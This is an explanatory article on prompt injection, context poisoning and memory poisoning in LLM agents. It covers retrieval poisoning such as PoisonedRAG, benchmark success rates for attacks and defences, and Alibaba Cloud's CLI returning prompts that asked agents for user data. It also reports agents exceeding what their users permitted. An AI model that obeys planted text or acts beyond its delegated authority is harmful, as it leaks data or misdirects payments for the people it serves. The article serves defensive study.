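# Prompt Injection, Context Poisoning and Memory Manipulation: Attacks on What AI Applications Read

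## What an AI application feeds its model

Prompt injection, context poisoning and memory manipulation are attacks on applications built around a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Without altering the model, the attacker plants text somewhere the application will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an inbox, and the application passes it to the model along with everything else. In prompt injection, the model acts on the planted text as an instruction, although its writer had no authority to give one. In context poisoning, the attacker plants false or slanted material where the model will rely on it, and this material need not contain an instruction. In memory manipulation, which most papers call memory poisoning, the attacker causes an AI assistant to store the attacker's content in its long-term notes and load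 it again in later sessions.

Prompt injection, context poisoning and memory manipulation all target the prompt layer, which consists of everything an application assembles for the model to read before responding and the software that does this. A person who types one line into an assistant usually sees very little of this layer.

### Tokens and the single sequence

Software converts text into tokens before a model processes it. A token is usually a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives it as a number. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that takes one sequence of tokens and produces another. The input sequence for a single call is the context, and the context window is the limit on its length. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has a window of a million tokens. Answers can get worse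 well before the input reaches the limit, so developers have reason to be selective about what they include.

The application chooses afresh for every call. A chat feels continuous because the application sends the earlier messages again each time, with the new one at the end. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the assembly as a formula:

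$$C = \mathcal{A}(c_{\text{instr}},\, c_{\text{know}},\, c_{\text{tools}},\, c_{\text{mem}},\, c_{\text{state}},\, c_{\text{query}})$$

The pieces are the standing instructions, retrieved knowledge, descriptions of the available tools, stored memory, the current state of the user or the surroundings, and the user's request. The function $\mathcal{A}$ formats each piece and joins them end to end. The model then produces an output $Y$ one token at a time, with probability

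$$P(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, C)$$

so that each new token $y_t$ depends on the tokens already produced and on the whole of $C$. There is only one $C$. The formula has no separate input for orders and another for reference material, which is part of the reason a model can mistake one for the other.

Developers mark the boundaries between messages. OpenAI (2025) documents the format that its gpt-oss models expect, in which a reserved token opens each message and a short header gives the message's role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). Other reserved tokens separate the header from the content and close the message. A user's question about the weather and the weather service's reply therefore reach the model as parts of the same sequence, and the header distinguishes them.

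### Who can write to each part

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and the application puts it at the start of the context on every call. It can run to several hundred lines, as it does for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI uses the word "system" only for messages it adds itself, and calls the application builder's instructions the developer message. Outsiders normally cannot edit the system prompt, but coding agents can also take standing guidance from project files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a project's CLAUDE.md files into the context at the start, so anyone who can edit those files can change that guidance.

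Tool descriptions give each tool's name, what it does and what arguments it needs. The developer, the user or an outside company may have written them. Many outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, points out that an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers during a conversation, so a tool's description may differ from the one that was there when the user installed it.

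In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds the best matches to the context. A common method converts the request and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, then picks the passages nearest the request. Many applications retrieve passages before calling the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an increasingly common alternative, in which the agent keeps only file paths, links or saved queries and uses them to open material when it is needed. In both cases, the text comes from whoever could put a document where the search would find it.

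Tool results, which include file contents, error messages, web pages and emails, are the part most open to outsiders. Stored memory is less private than it looks, because it consists of the assistant's own notes from earlier sessions, which can include material it read at the time.

Model developers have specified how much weight a model should give each part. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, and a model should follow instructions in them only if a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise treats documents, search results and tool results as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but should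 not simply carry them out.

These statements describe how the companies want their models to behave, but nothing enforces them when the context is assembled. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, goes further and writes that tool outputs typically enter the context "without explicit trust marking". That is slightly too strong for a format like OpenAI's, where the header names the tool that fetched the text. But the header doesn't identify who wrote the text, so a message from the finance director and a message from a stranger arrive under the same label.

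### An office assistant and one ordinary request

Suppose a small firm uses an assistant that can search and read the office mailbox, forward messages, pay invoices from the firm's account and save notes about how its user likes things done. The office manager asks it to pay this month's invoice from the print shop. Just before the model decides on the payment, its context contains roughly the following, apart from the record of its own earlier requests:

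- System prompt, from the developer: act as an office assistant; pay only suppliers on the approved list; ask before paying more than €1,000.
- Tool descriptions, from the developer and the makers of any outside tools: search mail, read a message, forward a message, pay an invoice, save a note.
- Stored memory, from earlier sessions: the user wants a copy of every paid invoice sent to the bookkeeper.
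- Retrieved document, from whoever maintains the firm's files: the approved-supplier list, with bank details.
- User message, from the office manager: please pay this month's invoice from the print shop.
- Tool result, from the print shop: an email with an invoice for €480.

The office manager typed one item on this list and may never have seen two or three of the others. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can supply the last item.

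### The agent loop

An assistant of this kind is an agent, meaning a model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools, read the results and act again. The model itself only produces tokens. To use a tool it produces a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and ordinary software carries the request out. The print shop's invoice might go like this:

1. The application loads the stored preferences and the supplier list, joins them to the system prompt and the tool descriptions, adds the office manager's message and sends everything to the model.
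2. The model produces a request to search the mailbox. The application runs the search and adds the results to the end of the context.
3. The application sends the whole sequence again, now longer. The model requests the full text of one message, and the application fetches the email and its invoice.
4. On the next pass the model requests a payment of €480. The application makes the payment and adds the confirmation.
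5. The model requests a copy of the invoice for the bookkeeper, and then a saved note that the print shop now bills monthly. The application forwards the message and writes the note to the memory store.
6. The model produces a message with no tool call in it. The application shows this message to the office manager and waits.

Tirmazi and colleagues give the general algorithm, which has the same structure. An inner loop of model calls and tool calls runs until the model requests no more tools, inside an outer loop that waits for the user. They report that popular coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, share this core design. One user message can trigger dozens of passes through the inner loop.

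Text the model has read stays in its context. Bolin explains that in Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, partly so that the server can reuse earlier computation. So the email from step 3 is still in the context when the model requests the payment and when it writes the note.

Long jobs eventually fill the context window. The application then usually compacts the history, which means replacing it with a summary, often written by the model itself, and continuing from that. Later compactions work from earlier summaries, because going back to the full record each time would be slow and expensive. Details are lost in the process. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context, ran it through Anthropic's compaction service and then asked whether particular items had been on the list. The answers were close to random guessing. The test was harsh, since few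 tasks need exact recall of thousands of entries, but it shows that a summary may lose any given fact, including a warning.

Compaction extends a session, but long-term memory outlives it because it is stored outside the context window. The invoice assistant uses long-term memory in steps 1 and 5, and real products work in much the same way. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, Claude checks a memory directory before it starts a task, saves files there as it works and reads them back in later conversations. The application performs each of these operations at the model's request, so saving a memory is another tool call. A memory can also be used outside the product that created it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office assistant, shares a single memory with the company's chat product, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and users can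 view, edit or delete its contents.

### Where the checks sit

Developers can inspect what passes through this loop at several points. An input filter checks text before the model reads it. In a plain chatbot, that text is the user's message. The invoice assistant also reads a supplier list, stored notes and an email, which arrive at different times, so a filter that checks only what the office manager typed would miss the print shop's email.

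An action check comes between a tool call and its execution, such as between the model's request for a payment and the payment itself in step 4. The check may be a fixed rule, a second model or a person who has to click "approve". In OpenAI's gpt-oss format, software can detect when to apply it because the model ends a tool call with one reserved token and a finished answer with another. The check is the last point at which software can stop a mistaken action, and OpenAI lists sending an email and deleting a file as actions that may be difficult or impossible to undo. Coverage varies within a single product. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits. A developer also has to decide what counts as an action, since most people would want a check on payments but fewer would think to put one on saving the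 note in step 5.

An output filter runs in step 6, after the loop has ended, and examines the finished answer before the user sees it. Chu considers input and output filters sufficient for a model that takes one input, gives one output and keeps nothing, but insufficient for an agent with tools and memory. In the invoice example, the money has left the account and the note is in storage by the time the output filter runs.

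### How this differs from poisoning the training data

The word "poisoning" also has an older use in machine learning. A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit a body of example text. In training-data poisoning, the attacker slips material into that text and so changes the model itself. Every application that uses the model inherits the change, whatever its context contains. The attacks in the invoice example do not change the weights. Removing the planted text from the context and the memory store makes the model's input clean again, although it does not recover a payment already made.

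A planted memory and poisoned weights can look alike from outside. The memory may do nothing until a session weeks later, and a model with poisoned weights may behave normally until a trigger appears. Chu distinguishes them by where the planted content is stored. A false memory is an entry in a store, so someone who audits the store across sessions may find it. Poisoned weights leave no such entry, and Chu cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove triggers that earlier training had introduced.

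The two attacks also require different access. To poison a model's weights, an attacker needs access to the training data or to the supply chain that delivers the finished model, whereas anyone who can email the firm can get text to the invoice assistant.

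## Prompt injection and why models fall for it

Suppose the print shop's email contains the invoice and a sentence telling the assistant to forward the firm's recent bank correspondence to an outside address. If the assistant does so, the sender has carried out a prompt injection without breaking into the mailbox or changing any software. The print shop, unlike the office manager, is not entitled to give the assistant orders, but the model followed the print shop's instruction anyway.

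### How the attack got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted several examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, failing to translate a passage from English into French as instructed. The passage contained a different instruction, and GPT-3 followed that one instead, even when the prompt included a warning that the passage might contain directions designed to trick it.

The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was worried because companies were already building products by writing a prompt and joining a stranger's text to it. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

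Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published a paper on such attacks that November. It covered goal hijacking, which diverts the model to a different task, and prompt stealing, which gets it to disclose its standing instructions. In these early cases the attacker typed the text into the application as a user, which is called direct prompt injection. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material that the application fetches for itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, credits them with demonstrating this against several deployed applications. The print shop's email is an example of indirect prompt injection.

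The indirect form matters more for agents, because most of what they do is fetch outside text. It can also harm innocent users. A person who hijacks a translation bot by typing into it mostly embarrasses the bot's owner, but the office manager in the invoice example did nothing wrong and may never see the sentence that caused the damage. Research has also turned to the indirect form. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks and counted 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect.

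### A formal definition

The most widely used formal definition comes from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. A user wants an application to carry out a target task $t$, which consists of an instruction $s^t$ and some data $x^t$. The application joins the two and sends them to the model $f$, which returns

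$$f(s^t \oplus x^t)$$

where $\oplus$ means joining text end to end. The attacker has a different task in mind, the injected task $e$, with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. Using some method $\mathcal{A}$, the attacker combines these with the original data to make compromised data

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

and the model now returns $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$. A prompt injection attack, on this definition, modifies the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

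Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring manager who uses an application to screen résumés. The target instruction is to determine whether the applicant has at least three years' experience with a particular programming library, and the data is the text of the résumé. An applicant without the experience adds a line instructing the model to answer yes. The attack succeeds if the model answers yes because of that line.

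In this account, the attacker can add anything to the data but cannot change the instruction, and the model's weights have not been poisoned. The attacker does not need to know the system prompt or which model the application uses. The definition helps testers because they can measure success by checking which task the application carried out.

The definition has two limitations. First, it has no term for authority. It treats everything in $s^t$ as an instruction and everything in $x^t$ as data, and assumes that someone can tell the two apart. Second, the words "instead of" are too strict for agents. If an assistant pays the print shop correctly but also forwards the bank correspondence, it has completed both tasks, and the attack has still succeeded. Later benchmarks for agents therefore score the user's task and the attacker's goal separately.

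### Why jailbreaking is a different problem

In jailbreaking, a user tries to make a model break its own rules, for example by getting it to write weapon instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. People often call this prompt injection, but Willison (2024) objects to that usage. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his distinction, in which prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. An attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text.

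Forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an office assistant, and no rule about harmful content forbids it. It becomes harmful when the wrong person asks for it. So a model could refuse every dangerous request from a user and still forward the firm's correspondence to anyone who emails it instructions.

The categories overlap a little. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that some jailbreaks work by making a user's message look like the developer's system prompt. They count these jailbreaks as prompt injection too, because the user is claiming the developer's authority.

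### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an already well-known attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send requests to a database. A carelessly written website builds each request by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, into its own SQL code. A visitor can then type something that ends the username early and adds a command, which the database will run. The command can copy or delete everything in the database.

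Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a request with a placeholder where the username should go, and supplies the username separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to look up, never as part of the command.

In 2022 Willison hoped language models would offer something similar, with one input for the instruction and others for named blocks of data. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that attacks placed in the input still worked. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 Willison thought parameterised prompts were extremely difficult,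 perhaps impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that a database processes commands and data differently, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can tell it which part of the text is data, but it has no built-in distinction to enforce. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

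The main worry is that engineers who take prompt injection for a new kind of SQL injection will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, install whatever a vendor sells under that description, and consider the problem solved. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can always trick into using its privileges for them, and building the rest of the system on that assumption. The history of SQL injection is not encouraging either. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had widely come to depend on databases, and it took about a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

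This seems right as practical advice, but the point about next tokens is weaker than it appears. A system that predicts the next token could still receive, with each input token, a reliable signal of whether it is instruction or data. Current models mostly don't get such a signal, but researchers have built some that do.

### Is the weakness structural?

Many security researchers go further than saying that prompt injection is hard to stop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, for example, describes it as an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove. The usual argument has three premises:

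- Everything a model reads arrives in one sequence.
- Developers train models to follow the instructions they read.
- Many useful tasks require a model to act on text it finds in data.

If all three hold, there will always be some planted text that the model treats as something to act on, but each of the three needs qualifying.

An ordinary model does receive everything in one sequence, but the sequence includes role labels. How much the model relies on them is an open question. To measure this, Ye and colleagues wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from the differences the labels made to that activity.

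They next applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the user's messages as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still put the average probability that these messages were user text at 76–88%, and the probability that they were tool output never exceeded 20%. The models internally represent text that sounds like a user as user text, largely regardless of its label.

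This appears to affect behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, using a command hidden in a web page, and grouped them by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's. Success rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Some of that increase could reflect wording that makes models more compliant for other reasons, although the relationship held when the researchers controlled for the planted text's claimed source. The four models they probed were mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (weights), so the largest models may behave differently.

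A single sequence also need not be an unmarked one. A model begins by converting each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and normally a word gets the same embedding in an order as in a document. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this. If $E_x$ is the usual embedding of token $x$, their models use

$$\text{embedding}(x) = \begin{cases} E_x & \text{if } x \text{ is part of an instruction} \\ R\,E_x & \text{if } x \text{ is part of the data} \end{cases}$$

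where $R$ is a fixed rotation that takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees. Every data token then carries a mark from the first layer onwards. The application applies the mark, so an outsider cannot remove it by writing something clever in the document.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models this way on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples that contained no attacks. To measure how well a model separated instructions from data, they inserted an unrelated command into one or the other and gave the model credit if it followed the command in the instructions but not in the data. The fine-tuned models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than ordinary models that used special tokens as boundaries. On four benchmarks of indirect injection, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

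So part of the weakness is a design choice that developers could change. But the attacks still worked, though less often, when every token of data carried a mark that attackers couldn't forge. The test conditions also favoured the defence, since the models were small (13 billion parameters at most), each test was a single exchange, and the application knew in advance which text was data.

The premise about following instructions was accurate for GPT-3 but is a poor description of newer models. When Ye and colleagues hid a conventional injection in a web page that an agent had to summarise, it succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model except the small gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Developers now train models to give less weight to instructions from less trusted sources, and this works against familiar attacks.

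Ye and colleagues doubt that it works for the right reason. A model might ignore a planted command because it identifies the command as coming from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to unfamiliar attacks. A new type of injection they devised succeeded in more than half of attempts on the same task, so they conclude that the models had largely memorised attack patterns. The two kinds of resistance could coexist, and one new attack can't show that a model is entirely unable to identify where text comes from. Still, the premise would be more accurate if it said that models follow instructions that seem to come from someone entitled to give them, and that attackers can often fake that appearance.

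Models need to act on text they find in data, and this is the hardest cause of prompt injection to engineer away. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The sentence about approval is a factual claim with no instruction in it, and the assistant should act on it if it is true. A defence that prevents outside text from influencing actions will block real approvals as well as false ones.

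One test of how systems handle claims of authorisation used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause said that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors, given only the emails, could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is a little unfair because nothing in the email reveals whether the claim is true, but it does show what a detector misses when it can't see the user's request.

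The assistants also did poorly. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply in 54% of cases with the false claim of authority and 50% without it. The claim made little difference because the model already misjudged what its user had permitted. A version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection sent replies even more often, in 88% of cases with the claim and 85% without it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have assumed a simpler setting, in which outside text should never lead to an action.

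They also offer an impossibility argument. When an agent decides whether to act, it has some verified evidence $z$ and some unverified claims $u$. Imagine two situations in which $z$ and $u$ are identical. In one the department head really did approve the refund, and in the other an attacker made the approval up. The agent cannot tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability $p$ in both. It wrongly refuses the honest request with probability $1-p$ and wrongly grants the fraudulent one with probability $p$, and

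$$(1-p) + p = 1$$

whatever $p$ is. The agent can trade one error for the other, but it cannot reduce both.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends on two situations looking the same, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say plainly that their theorem does not establish how often that happens. An agent can tell the real approval from the fake one by checking a cryptographic signature, looking in the approvals database or asking the user. The argument is a good reason to give agents ways to check what they read, but it is weaker evidence that language models have a special defect, because it would also apply to a human clerk with a forged letter.

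The particular weakness of models is that they are easily convinced. In 150 scenarios, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacking model revise its emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The revised emails supplied false context that made a reply seem authorised, and the assistant replied in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The best revised emails also worked on other companies' models, from 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 to 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacking model had a copy of the assistant's system prompt, which a real attacker might not have.

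I therefore read "structural" narrowly. Better architecture could make models much less likely to mistake who is speaking, but it would not establish whether an honest-looking claim is true.

### When the user says to follow the text

Suppose a user tells a help-desk agent to open a support ticket and do whatever it says. If the ticket asks the agent to reset the password of the person who wrote it, the agent should do so. If the ticket asks the agent to make that person an administrator, most people would call that an attack. The notation of Liu and colleagues does not distinguish between the two tickets. In both cases, the target instruction is to follow the instruction in the data, so an agent that follows it has accomplished the target task.

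Wang and colleagues call jobs of this kind context-dependent tasks, because the agent's next step depends on something it finds while working. Their examples include following the instructions in a project's README file, filling in an account number from a document, choosing between two actions based on what a tool returns, and picking the cheapest item from a list. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not support such tasks, because those defences treat the user's original prompt as the only legitimate source of direction. None of the five benchmarks they examined included such a task, so a defence could score well on all five while making an agent useless for much real work.

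They built a benchmark to fill the gap and ran eight defences on it. Progent and Melon, two defences that monitor tool calls, stopped almost all attacks that abuse a delegation like the one in the ticket example. Both did little against attacks that altered an account number or fed the agent a false condition, since the resulting tool call looked normal. Progent also completed fewer than 30% of tasks when there was no attack, so some of its security came from preventing the agent from doing its work. All the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models would probably give different rates.

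The two tickets differ in authority. The user gave the ticket some authority, within unwritten limits that any colleague would understand. OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows this kind of delegation, but a model still has to work out how far it extends. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 scenarios in which a user delegated a narrow range of actions to someone, who then asked for something outside that range. With no earlier requests to consider, three leading models complied 30–36% of the time. After seeing one to ten legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 about 24%.

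Stating the limits helped more. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a request the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. None of these cases involved an attacker, so a tired or careless colleague could cause the same mistake.

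### Changing the task without replacing it

A buyer on an online marketplace disputes an order for a damaged item, and the platform's agent has to settle the dispute. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but in the evidence the buyer cites a refund policy that doesn't exist and claims $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, the amount is wrong, even though the agent has done the job it was given with the right tool and for the right customer.

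Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this "task tampering". The definition by Liu and colleagues just about covers it, since they allow the attacker's desired response to be "a limited modification of the correct one", and their résumé example changes a no to a yes. But most benchmarks test only planted instructions that direct the agent to a separate task.

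Zhang and colleagues propose that planted content is an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. The buyer has no authority over the refund amount, so the false policy counts as an injection. If the task had been to record the buyer's stated reason for the refund, a lie about the damage would be misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that reason. The definition can also classify the support tickets, provided someone has settled how much authority the ticket carries. It is broader than common usage because it includes false statements that contain no instructions, which others would class as context poisoning.

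Their benchmark, published in November 2026, has 90 cases set in a company office, an open-source software project and a marketplace. In each case the user's request names the source that should settle the decision, so it is clear which source has authority. Two annotators checked each case for validity and agreed on 92% of judgements. For each case the researchers wrote attacks that aimed at the same harmful result by targeting different beliefs of the agent. Some told the agent what outcome to pursue. Others misstated the rules, the consequences of an action, the actions available, the meaning of a figure on the screen or the current state of affairs. This gave 1,343 attacks, plus 90 that combined several approaches.

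With no defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models, from 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek V3.1. Telling the agent what outcome to pursue, which is closest to a conventional injection, worked 15.0% of the time. False rules worked 21.2% of the time, false limits on the available actions 19.0%, and false statements about the current state 18.6%. Models were also less likely to call these three kinds of false claim manipulation, even when they resisted them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted an attack on its objective, it flagged manipulation 69% of the time, and its rate was lowest for misstatements of fact.

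Zhang and colleagues then repeated the attacks against seven defences. The figures are averages across the five models.

| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool output from other text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
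| DRIFT, isolator only | Removes text that looks like an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks tool calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit a generated policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or unsuspicious content supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Requires key values to come from trusted sources | 1.3% | 13.3% |

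Progent barely helped because a policy for settling refund disputes has to permit refunds. On the two models examined closely, Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked fewer than 10% of the agents' tampered calls. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but also most of the legitimate work. The DRIFT isolator performed best overall, cutting attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but it left false statements about the current state at 12.1%.

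The models in this study are behind the best now available, so the absolute rates probably overstate the danger to an agent running on one of the latest models. The study also paired every attack with a task it could affect, which an outside attacker can't arrange in practice. But real users seldom say which record should settle a dispute, and in that respect the rates may understate the danger. I would put less weight on the percentages than on the overall pattern, which is that a defence that looks for commands will miss many false claims.

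### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer's report in early December 2026 that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun returning instructions meant for AI agents. After about an hour of normal use, ordinary queries about the developer's cloud account started to fail, and some returned a long block of English text instead of an answer. The text asked the agent to send back information that the queries didn't need: the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address on the user's code commits, the location of the code repository, and the agent's own task, instructions and permitted tools.

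The developer sent nothing and repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain, which suggests that the prompts came from the service itself and not from a tampered copy of the tool. On December 2 the company confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of calls from an agent, and said it would use the details only for security. It also promised that such information "will no longer be returned as prompts".

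No outsider was involved and, if the company's account is right, nobody meant to harm the customer, so the case is awkward for any definition that starts from a malicious attacker. It is simpler to judge by authority. Alibaba Cloud can decide who uses its servers, refuse requests and ask customers to prove who they are, but it has no authority to direct a customer's agent to collect information from the customer's computer. It can also set conditions for access, which a customer can refuse when asked directly. These prompts went instead to the agent, which might have complied before the customer saw them. They were an attempted prompt injection, whatever the motive, because Alibaba Cloud had no authority to give the agent those instructions.

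The certificate check confirmed where the text came from, but an agent that trusted anything from a verified source would still have handed over the data.

The company blamed a high rate of calls, but the developer got the same response from a single request, as long as it included the tool's exact identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

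## Context poisoning by false or slanted material

The invoice assistant takes the print shop's bank details from the firm's approved-supplier list. An attacker who can edit that list could add a line ordering the assistant to send all payments to a new account, or could add no order and only replace the print shop's account number with the new one. Either edit would send the €480 to the same account.

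The order is a prompt injection, while the false account number is context poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or slanted material that the model relies on while doing its proper task. The assistant finds the invoice, confirms that the print shop is an approved supplier, checks that the amount is under €1,000 and pays the account on file. A conscientious new employee would probably do the same. Marking every token of the file as data, as Zverev and colleagues did, would not help, because the assistant is supposed to use the account number as data.

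Zhang, Bertran and colleagues would call both edits injections, since the attacker has no authority over the firm's bank details. Keeping the terms separate is still useful because models resist planted orders better than planted claims. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two by hiding text in parts of a web page that software reads but visitors don't see. One version ordered the agent to recommend a product, and the other presented supposed evidence for the same product. Across 13 models, the orders succeeded in 0.3% of cases and the false evidence in 2.4%. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, the rates were 2.3% and 18.2%.

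### How retrieval chooses a document

Retrieval-augmented generation depends on a score for how closely each passage matches the question. The application first splits its documents into passages, often of about 100 words. Small models called encoders then convert the passages and the question into vectors, the lists of numbers that the application compares. For a question $Q$ and a collection of passages $\mathcal{D} = \{T_1, \dots, T_d\}$, the score of passage $T_i$ is

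$$S(Q, T_i) = \text{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders and Sim is a standard measure of how closely two vectors match. The application adds the $k$ passages with the highest scores to the context. If $\mathcal{E}_k(Q; \mathcal{D})$ is that set, the model's answer is $\text{LLM}(Q, \mathcal{E}_k(Q; \mathcal{D}))$.

The score depends on subject matter and wording. It does not measure whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so a false statement about the print shop's bank details can score as high as the correct one.

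### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a planted passage $P$ must meet. First, the retriever must select it, so that $P \in \mathcal{E}_k(Q; \mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$, where $\Gamma$ is everything the attacker has added to the collection. Second, the model must give the attacker's chosen answer $R$ after reading $P$. They test the second condition with $P$ as the only passage in the context.

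The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted such passages, the retriever selected them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. They also tried text designed only to sway the model. The retriever never selected it, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 2% of questions.

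Material meets the second condition, "believed", if it changes what the model does, even if the model doesn't accept it as true. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), researchers planted a made-up concept, with a backstory, in material that models used to rank options. When asked directly whether the concept was real, most models called it fake in 62–95% of trials, yet it still influenced their rankings. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a case in which fabricated evidence increased GPT-5's stated belief in a false claim and changed the advice it gave. A developer therefore can't establish that an application is safe by asking its model whether a planted claim is true.

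### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each of three standard question sets and picked a wrong answer to each question, such as Tim Cook for the name of OpenAI's chief executive. They added five passages supporting each wrong answer to a collection of 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine passages. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not see the collection, query the model or use the retriever.

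With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. With GPT-4, it did so for 97%, 93% and 92%. An agent that chose its own searches gave the attacker's answer less often, at 72%, 58% and 52%. Zou and colleagues also planted explicit instructions to give the wrong answer, which worked on PaLM 2 62%, 93% and 71% of the time.

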